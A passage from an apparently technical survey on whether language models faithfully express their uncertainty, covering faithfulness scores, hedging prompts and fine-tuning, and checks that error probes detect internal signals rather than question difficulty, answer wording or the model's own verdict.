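3. Rate the decisiveness of the wording, dec(A), which is the probability that a reader would give to A from the wording alone. In practice, another language model does the rating.
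4. Compute faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over all assertions.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two assertions. Suppose every sample agrees with the first and 90% agree with the second, while the judge rates their decisiveness at 1.0 and 0.5. The gaps between agreement and decisiveness are 0 and 0.4, so faithfulness is 0.8. The response loses points because it hedges a date that the model nearly always gives.

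For the four invented questions, we assume that the model gives its most frequent answer and that each different answer among the ten samples counts as evidence against that answer. The table compares unhedged answers with answers that all contain "possibly", which we rate at 0.5.

| | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness, stated flatly | Faithfulness, with "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
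| **Q2** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Q3** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Q4** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The unhedged answer to Q3 is wrong, but it is perfectly faithful to the model's confidence. Adding "possibly" would usefully warn the user but halve the faithfulness score.

The result for Q4 depends on how the judge compares answers. *MetaFaith* counts the samples that *support* the assertion, and a sample that names a different answer doesn't, so the confidence is 0.4. The formula above counts only contradictions. If Q4 is like the question about the fire triangle, "heat" and "oxygen" don't contradict each other, so the confidence is 1.0 and an unhedged answer is perfectly faithful. A confidence of 1.0 seems better here, because the model has nothing to be unsure about.

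### Scoring a whole test set

A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is usually confident. If a model gives 100 answers without expressing any doubt, and its confidence is 1.0 in 80 of them and 0.4 in the other 20, its average faithfulness is 0.88.

The 2024 paper therefore introduced a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts responses into ten equally wide bins by confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and averages the ten results, so every level of confidence counts equally, however rare. Perfect faithfulness scores 1, and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 if its answers are spread over all ten bins.

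Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but other uninformative strategies score higher. If a model adds "possibly" to every answer, and that wording has a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25, which gives a cMFG of 0.75. A score in the 0.70s is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless the researchers also show that decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

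### Asking models to hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, using 1,000 questions from each. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how much the answers agreed and how decisively they were worded. Its decisiveness ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, which is decent but leaves a lot of noise in individual scores.

Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54. They often didn't hedge at all, even when their samples disagreed widely. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2, and no wording worked best for every model. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence remained weak.

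Liu and colleagues then wrote "metacognitive" prompts, which describe the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction, and human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

To check whether the description mattered, they removed it and kept the examples of hedges. On PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction, 0.68 to 0.69 with the examples of hedges, and 0.75 with the full prompt. Across the four models, the examples alone produced between half and nearly four fifths of the improvement over the simple instruction. Since more hedging can raise cMFG even when the hedges are badly placed, most of this improvement is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

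Human ratings of decisiveness may also misjudge a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of confidence. A user could learn what the word means when that model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges this consistently, with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the sample agreement of all the sentences in which a model used it, then checked how well this average predicted the sample agreement of new sentences with the same hedge.

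The average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. So even a user who had learned what "perhaps" means in a model's trivia answers would often misread it in the model's mathematics answers.

Across datasets, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, distinguished fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but not between one hedge and another. The order of its expressions had a rank correlation of 0.88 between datasets when Liu and Cohan included the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions, but only 0.27 without it. The correlation dropped by a similar amount for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not drop for a smaller Qwen model.

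Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt like those in *MetaFaith*. In all four models they tested, it made average confidence more similar across different hedges. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of these averages (their standard deviation divided by their mean) fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt can therefore make a model sound suitably cautious to people while making its choice of hedge less informative.

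### Training on the model's own agreement

Sample agreement can also serve as a training label. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used it in a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Translate this share into a phrase, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9, based on research into how people understand such phrases.
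4. Have another language model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers.

No step requires a reference answer. The training data keeps the model's answers in their original proportions, so fine-tuning should change how the model expresses its answers but not the answers themselves. In tests with one of the models, the distribution of answers barely shifted, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

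Fine-tuning raised cMFG on PopQA from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 for three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Asking the models to hedge, without fine-tuning, gave 0.55–0.59. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, was fine-tuned only on PopQA but also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets.

These scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would get for always answering "possibly", though the fine-tuned models improved on that by using a wide range of hedges. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts agreement as a number, and it scored higher than the version with hedges (0.81 against 0.78). But about 80% of its predictions on PopQA were between 0.2 and 0.7, and none were above 0.8. Predictions near the middle tend to avoid large gaps, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that this version tracks confidence better.

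Some of the hedged answers also read like denials of the answer they are meant to give. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo2 13B replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, a hedge that matches the low agreement between samples. On PopQA, 54% of the answers fell under "impossible" or "almost impossible".

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The models earned a higher reward when these scores were close to the sample agreement. They also had to predict what share of their scores would be close enough. If F is the actual share and F′ the prediction, the accuracy of the prediction is

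Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

When a response is more faithful than the model's other attempts at the same question, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the better the model predicted that response's faithfulness. If two equally faithful responses have Z values of 1.0 and 0.5, their advantages are multiplied by 2.0 and 1.5, so the model learns more from the first. In a separate stage, another language model can turn the confidence scores into hedges.

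The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They used a revised score, cMFG*, because the original depends on how a model's confidence is distributed. For example, averaging over the occupied confidence bins gives a model that always sounds certain 0.75 if its answers fall only in the top five bins and 0.25 if they fall only in the bottom five. On the revised score, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Much larger commercial models with metacognitive prompts scored between 0.61 (GPT-5) and 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

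This is the best evidence so far that models can learn to report sample agreement. The trained models did about equally well at every level of confidence, which a model that always gave the same middling score could not do.

The benefit of having models predict their own faithfulness is less certain. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored only 0.51 with the ordinary method. Llama already scored 0.77 without the extra step. The reward also included correctness and ordinary calibration, so training did not rely on the inside standard alone. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.41, which suggests the other rewards had an effect too.

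### Comparing verbal judgements with string probabilities

Sampling only estimates a model's output distribution. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can compute the exact probability it assigns to a sentence and compare this with its answer to a question about that sentence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) does this for 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

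Their first experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

- The direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. A difference of 3 means that the model finds the first sentence about 20 times as probable as the second.
- The verbal measure comes from questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" It compares the probabilities of the two possible replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

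Most models did well on both measures, so they evidently understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs on which the models didn't all agree, the correlation between a model's verbal and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25.

Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's verbal answers predict *its own* probabilities better than they predict another model's. Any two models trained on similar text have similar probabilities, and a model is always most similar to itself, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They instead measured how similar each pair of models was and looked for an advantage beyond what similarity would predict. They found none in a set of models that included versions of OLMo2 differing only in the random numbers used to start training. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings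 of words, gave the same result.

This design needs no answer key or judge. It tests whether a model's words match its confidence only because the question looks hard, a possibility that cMFG leaves open. A similar model could detect that apparent difficulty just as well.

The result has limits. Song and colleagues asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model was more likely to produce. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, so a model could reasonably answer these two questions differently. Earlier work that Song and colleagues discuss found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after training for that task and without the same control for similarity. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. A test of grammar also doesn't show whether models can sense uncertainty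 about facts.

### Objections to the inside standard

One objection is that a model may be unable to detect sample agreement, because agreement is measured across many runs and no single run has access to the others. Proponents reply that the computation that produces an answer also determines how much the samples will vary, so the information is available in a single run. The training results support this, since Eikema and colleagues' models learned to predict agreement without drawing further samples, even on unfamiliar datasets.

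However, the models could have learned this from the questions alone. Most models give varying answers about obscure people, so a model could learn to hedge whenever a name is rare. Yona and colleagues raise this possibility and call for tests that can rule it out. Until someone runs such tests on the fine-tuned models, their high scores show only that the models can predict their uncertainty, which they could do without sensing it.

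Researchers also choose what to count as intrinsic confidence. Liu and colleagues used sample agreement in the main experiments of *MetaFaith* because other measures had matched the models' wording poorly in early tests. This choice probably favoured the models, so it doesn't undermine the finding that untrained models do badly. It would be a more serious problem for a study that claimed to find good self-knowledge.

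A second objection is that agreement depends on the temperature and the prompt. If each answer to Q2 is a single token, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the first to 0.53. With greedy decoding, the confidence is always 1.0. The faithfulness of a flat answer therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.53 to 1.0, although the model has not changed.

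Eikema and colleagues sample at temperature 1, which is reasonable because it uses the probabilities the model actually computed. Their fine-tuned OLMo2 13B also scored between 0.76 and 0.80 with three different ways of decoding its answers. *MetaFaith* instead obtained its comparison answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable strings rather than drawing answers in proportion to their probability. Agreement among such answers may differ from the chance that the model would give the same answer again, and the study left the effect of temperature to later work.

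The prompt is harder to standardise. Simhi and colleagues showed in experiments that a model can be reliably right with one prompt and confidently wrong with another, so a faithful report of confidence applies only to the question as the user asked it.

The most practical objection is that the standard does not protect users from confident errors. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned model can still mislead people by being confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues agree, and their definition still counts a confident error as a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one". They reply that only more knowledge can fix such errors, and that developers should pursue both knowledge and faithfulness. They compare a good model to a doctor, whom patients trust to distinguish firm diagnoses from guesses, not to know everything.

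This is a fair defence of the inside standard as a measure of honesty, but it is less convincing as a plan for making models reliable, because Tan and colleagues found that repeated, identical errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. Hedging based on sample agreement can't help with these errors. An agent that searched the web only when it was unsure would also give its wrong answer to Q3 without searching.

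## Checking whether a signal belongs to the model or to the question

A model that hedges whenever a rare name appears may predict quite well how often its sampled answers agree, without using any information about its internal state. A probe can also predict errors by detecting questions that most models get wrong, or answers that would look bad to any reader. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with predictors that have no access to the model's internal state.

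The easiest of these predictors to run need only the text, so it makes sense to try them first and move on to the others only if the probe still predicts better.

### Features of the question

The first comparison is between the probe and a classifier that is given only simple facts about the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the year, subject area, length and keywords of the prompt. It treats a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that the probe outperforms this classifier, and notes that most probing studies skip the comparison.

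The same paper describes how a test set can inflate a probe's score. Suppose a benchmark combines easy questions about events before a model's training data ends with questions about later events. Nearly all the model's right answers will be in the first group, so a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's own benchmark therefore adds obscure questions about earlier facts, which the model often gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data.

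A question-only classifier can outperform a probe of the model's activations. Question length alone outperformed the linear probe for one of the models Lugoloobi and colleagues tested. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe that used activations from before the model began its answer.

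### The visible answer

A probe that reads activations during or after the answer can also pick up properties of the answer's text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested this by having models write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the answer's text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947. A probe on the activations reached 0.818, and combining the two did not improve the prediction. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, errors that are easy to see in the text.

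The study also shows how a bad label can create a signal. It first graded answers by the keywords they shared with the reference. When two language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. A probe trained on keyword labels can learn the grader's quirks instead of correctness. With those labels, probes reached an AUROC of 0.856 even on kinds of problem that were not in their training data, but the ten text features reached 0.870. Success on new kinds of problem therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found something internal to the model.

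These models were small, rarely succeeded, and failed in ways that were easy to see. A stronger model's wrong answers usually look much like its right ones, so text features should work less well there. The result is a good reason to run the comparison, but only weak evidence that the probe will do worse than text features.

A probe that loses to the text may still contain something the text lacks. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measure this directly. They build one strong baseline from the prompt, the answer's wording and form, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples, and then calculate

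gain = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline).

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. When the models had to produce catalogue numbers for known attack techniques and software weaknesses, activations added only 0.002 over the baseline for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, they added 0.029 and 0.060. Llama's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included its full response.

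The tiny gains on the first task are partly due to how errors were labelled. An answer counted as an error only if it contained a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong technique passed. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the numbers reached 0.98, which left the activations almost no room to improve the score. The multiple-choice gains are more informative, and suggest that activations contain some information about errors missing from the text and the output probabilities.

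### The model's output probabilities

Token probabilities are worth comparing separately, because a model's answer can hide most of the information in them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives an extreme example. Qwen3-0.6B was asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It was therefore right exactly when the conclusion was valid, so a probe for validity is also a probe for the model's errors.

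A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, on argument structures it had not seen in training. It would be easy to conclude that the model knew the answers but kept them to itself. However, the researchers also looked at the margin

m = logit(yes) − logit(no),

where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89, without any training.

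The model answers yes whenever the margin m is above zero. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and every margin was positive, so it always answered yes. For example, a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 would both get a yes. The margins rank the two correctly, but a cutoff of zero is too low to separate them. The shift therefore hurts accuracy but not AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

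If this explanation is correct, changing only the cutoff should fix the answers. The researchers chose a new cutoff, about 2.9, using 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly by moving the average margin close to zero.

Comparing the margin with the probe gives three possible diagnoses for a model whose answers carry no information:

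| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscalibrated** | high | high | a different cutoff |
| **Concealed** | near 0.5 | high | reading the activations |
| **Absent** | low | low | neither |

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe beat the margin by 0.076, so a small part was concealed. That difference shrank to 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

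To check that the method can also return the third diagnosis, "absent", the researchers used a maze task in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Each wrong position was the correct end of some other path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. "Absent" is slightly strong here, since a more flexible probe might have found more.

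On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The margin's advantage over guessing was less than half of the probe's, compared with more than four fifths on the logic task. The paper argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, which is true of its logic task but apparently not of its short mazes.

Some of the logic signal also came from the conclusions themselves, because an altered sentence often sounds implausible. A probe still reached 0.82 with the premises removed. When the wrong conclusions only swapped who did what, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises but only 0.59 without them, so the model evidently did some of the reasoning. But the signal was hardly specific to that model, since a probe for Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, reached 0.99 on the same test.

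### Another model's activations

If a second model's activations predict the first model's errors as well as its own activations do, the probe may be detecting only information that any capable model could extract from the question. *Masked by Consensus* tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each target model, it trained a self-probe on the target's own activations at the end of the question, and external probes on other models' activations for the same question. All the probes predicted whether the target model would answer correctly.

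Researchers have to train the external probe from scratch on the second model's activations. In *CHORD* (2026), detectors that worked well on one 8-billion-parameter model scored close to guessing when applied unchanged to another. This doesn't show that the signal was private to the first model, because two models can represent the same information in different directions.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Only Gemma 2 9B's self-probe reliably beat the best external probe on factual questions, by about 0.02 when the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model. Gemma's activations were also usually the best predictor of the other two models' errors, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

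But a tie between the probes is hard to interpret, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In this study, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An external probe that could perfectly predict whether its own model would be right would therefore also predict the target's result correctly on about 800 of 1,000 factual questions, without any information about the target.

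The researchers therefore also scored the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but still trained the probes on all the questions. Retraining on only the disagreements would have ruined the test, because in that subset the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong. An external probe could learn to detect when its own model is right and predict the opposite for the target, which would look like knowledge of the target.

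On the disagreements, self-probes beat the external probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. Adding the 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison made two of these nine advantages statistically insignificant. Self-probes had no advantage in mathematics.

The paper reports the factual gap as about 5% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The raw gain in AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.034, again with the larger model included. From these figures, the self-probes' AUROCs on the disagreements, averaged over layers, work out to only about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. So on an ordinary test set, a self-probe probably relies mostly on difficulty that the models share.

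A possible objection is that the questions on which models disagree are unusual. Many lie near the limit of what the models know, and self-probes might perform better on these for reasons unrelated to private information. The researchers reply that harder questions should reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes' performance fell more.

This deals with a general increase in difficulty, but external probes also have a disadvantage of their own. If they rely partly on signs that their own model will succeed, those signs mislead them on every question in the subset. The gap is still reasonable evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, since otherwise there would be no such signs to mislead the probe, but its size is a poor measure of how much the target's activations reveal about its own errors.

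The self-probes' advantage on factual questions first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which would fit a signal from recalling facts. The mathematics result does not rule out a private signal that arises while a model solves a problem, because the probes read only the question, before the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of working.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained two whole language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own results about as accurately as Qwen predicted them (69.4% and 69.0%). When they also saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, presumably because it knew more of the right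 answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. With the same total amount of data, its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers. It predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers (0.867 against 0.835). It also predicted the errors of Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers (0.876 against 0.853). The predictors relied partly on how an answer was phrased, and they were less accurate when they saw only the chosen option.

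This is a strong argument for pooling data from many models to catch errors. It is weaker evidence that models have no private information, because Xiao and colleagues used full test sets, where agreement between models can hide a small private signal. They also compared a trained predictor, which scored 0.849, with an untrained one, Llama-3-70B's own P(True), which scored 0.584.

The second model should be at least as capable as the first. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes on one model could detect false details in another model's text, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the first model's own text. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one that read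 activations from Qwen3-32B, the largest model. A researcher who compares a self-probe only with a weaker model could easily mistake general ability for self-knowledge.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Researchers can remove the effect of question difficulty by comparing the probe's scores for a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question. If the right answer scores higher more than half the time, the probe must be using something other than the question.

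Of the four invented questions, Q2 suits this test best. Its four right and six wrong samples make 24 pairs. Q1 and Q3 make none because all ten samples have the same grade, so the test doesn't help with confident errors. Q4 makes 21 pairs, but they are meaningless because its "wrong" answers were graded wrong only for being missing from the reference list. The probe must also read activations from after the model has begun to answer, because earlier activations are identical for every sample of the same question.

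In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model reasoned through artificial logic questions before giving a final answer. In an earlier test, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of one set of answers stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might only have been checking a finished answer. In the new test, the probe reads only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and responses that give an answer within those tokens are excluded.

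On the first set of questions, the probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, but this baseline contained no measure of difficulty. Kirin then generated 1,164 questions at the two hardest levels and added features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps to the baseline. On these questions, the baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95% interval for that gain just included zero.

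The comparison within questions was more favourable to the probe, which ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's signal therefore reflected more than the difficulty of the question.

The signal may not have been internal, though. A simple classifier given only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right. The probe may also have detected that the model was answering early. Across a larger group of 237 pairs, the model usually reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52% of the rest. It scored 53% on school mathematics problems and 57% on a sister model, both compatible with chance.

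Comparing answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation for the signal, but not the wording of the answers. A text classifier should therefore be tested in the same way as the probe.

### Surface cues in tests of introspection

Surface cues can also mislead researchers who ask models to report their own states. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new examples. When the labels came from the main direction of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the input's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) matched or outperformed the models, including Llama 3.1 70B. A model could therefore predict these labels without access to its own activations.

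In another version, Singh and colleagues took the labels from a probe they had trained on shuffled data, so the labels reflected an arbitrary direction in the activations with no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. This is only weak evidence that models cannot introspect at all, because monitoring an arbitrary direction would be of little use to a model. But it shows that the earlier success may have depended on the meaning of the inputs.

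In a 2025 experiment by Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues also repeated this experiment with open models and included trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could often distinguish altered activations from normal ones, but they also frequently reported altered activations when only the prompt had changed. They still couldn't tell altered activations from altered prompts when they had the option of reporting a manipulated prompt. These results are consistent with the models responding to anything unusual.

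The same confusion could affect an error probe that responds to strange questions, since strange questions are often hard. A test set should therefore include oddly worded questions that the model answers correctly.

Evidence on whether models have special access to their own behaviour is mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other's reactions to changed prompts as well as they predicted their own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour better than another model's explanations did. This advantage may come from private access, but an explanation can also show how a model usually reasons without reporting its current state. Neither study tested whether models can detect their own errors.

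### Larger models

Most of the probes in these comparisons read models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The main exception for factual errors is Qwen3-32B, which *Masked by Consensus* also used as a target. Its self-probe had the same small advantage on disagreements in two of the three factual datasets (0.022 and 0.015) and none in the third. Xiao and colleagues predicted the errors of models with up to 72 billion parameters, but from text.

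None of these studies trained an error probe on a leading commercial model, whose activations outside researchers usually cannot access. The result of doing so is hard to predict. A stronger model might track its knowledge better. But the difference between probe and margin nearly vanished as models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model's output probabilities might already contain almost everything a probe could read.

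### A checklist

The table lists the comparisons from least to most effort. A probe that passes all of them could still track the model's own verdict rather than correctness. Lu (2026) found that the two can conflict, in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*.

| Compare the probe with | If the probe does better, it isn't just reading |
|---|---|
| A classifier that sees simple features of the question | the question's length, topic or date |
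| A classifier that sees the full question and answer | cues in the wording that this classifier can detect |
| Token probabilities, with a fitted cutoff for yes/no answers | confidence that the output already shows |
| A new probe on an equally capable model, scored on all questions and on disagreements | difficulty that both models can recognise |
| A text classifier, on right and wrong answers to the same question | the question's difficulty or visible differences between the answers |

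## Checking whether a probe follows the truth or the model's own verdict

A probe that passes every comparison in the checklist evidently detects something inside the model, but that could be the model's self-judgement (its verdict on whether its own answer is correct). Because models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones, a probe trained on correctness may learn to track this verdict instead.

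An ordinary test set hardly distinguishes a probe that tracks correctness from one that tracks the model's own verdict. If the verdict matches the answer key on 90 of 100 answers, a probe that tracks only the verdict still correctly predicts whether those 90 answers are right. Only the other 10 can distinguish the two probes, because that is where their predictions differ.

Such conflicts can be rare, and one kind can be much more common than the other. At the rates Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 trivia answers would include about 167 wrong ones that the model endorsed, but only 15 right ones that it rejected.

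### Collecting conflicts

Lu built a test set with far more conflicts, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 film questions, which asked who played a given character. For each model, Lu:

1. sampled eight answers to every question at temperature 1;
2. kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random;
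3. asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct, and computed the probability of "Yes" relative to "No";
4. counted a probability of at least 0.7 as an endorsement and one of at most 0.3 as a rejection, and dropped the pair if either answer fell in between;
5. recorded the activations at the last token of each answer, in a run that did not include the judgement question.

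The third step resembles P(True), but Lu uses the result as a label, not as a predictor of correctness. Because of the fifth step, the activations cannot contain a reaction to the judgement question. Every answer then falls into one of four cells:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

The conflicts are in cells B and C, which make up 25% to 45% of the answers Lu kept. Lu selected the questions, so these percentages don't estimate how common conflicts are in normal use.

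To see what this selection does with the four invented questions, suppose the model endorses all its answers to Q1, Q3 and Q4 and rejects all its answers to Q2.

| | Cells of the ten samples | Would Lu keep the question? |
|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 10 in A | no |
| **Q2** | 4 in B, 6 in D | yes |
| **Q3** | 10 in C | no |
| **Q4** | 3 in A, 7 in C | yes |

Lu's test excludes Q3 because every answer to it is wrong. The test therefore leaves out errors that a model repeats every time, which are the clearest cases of a model endorsing a mistake.

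Q4 stays in, and seven of its answers are counted in C although they are acceptable. Grading mistakes can accumulate among the conflicts this way, because an acceptable answer that is missing from the key looks the same as an endorsed error. This flaw affected 159 of Lu's film questions, for which the data listed more than one actor, partly because the character's name was blank or just "Himself". Removing these questions barely changed the results.

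### How the directions add up

Lu computed directions from average activations instead of training a classifier. If μ_A is the average activation in cell A, and so on, the three main directions are:

mixed = μ_A − μ_D

self-judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The self-judgement direction is the average of two differences between endorsed and rejected answers, one taken among right answers and one among wrong answers. The correctness direction is the average of two differences between right and wrong answers, one taken among endorsed answers and one among rejected answers. The mixed direction uses only right answers the model endorsed and wrong answers it rejected, so it resembles what a probe learns when the two labels rarely conflict.

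The mixed direction is the sum of the other two, because when we add their formulas, μ_B and μ_C cancel and μ_A − μ_D remains. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the second is 3 for endorsed answers and 0 for rejected ones. The correctness direction is (1, 0), the self-judgement direction is (0, 3), and the mixed direction is (1, 3). To score an answer, we multiply its activation by the direction, number by number, and add the results.

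| Cell | Average activation | Score along the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 3) | 10 |
| **B** | (1, 0) | 1 |
| **C** | (0, 3) | 9 |
| **D** | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mixed direction scores endorsed wrong answers far above rejected right ones, but this would barely lower its AUROC on an ordinary test set. With 45 answers each in A and D and 5 each in B and C, the direction puts only 25 of the 2,500 pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.99. On the conflicts alone (B and C), its AUROC for correctness is 0.

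The gap of 8 between C and B is the squared length of the self-judgement direction minus the squared length of the correctness direction, or 3² − 1². So the conflict test shows which component is larger, but the smaller one may still be present. In the example, the mixed direction also scores A above C, which a direction that followed only the verdict could not do.

### What the directions predicted

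Lu fitted the directions on one kind of question, tested them on conflicts from the other kind, and averaged the results over the middle and later layers. Lu also computed a direction from correctness labels alone by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The test of this direction is the most relevant one for ordinary probing studies, which rarely collect verdicts.

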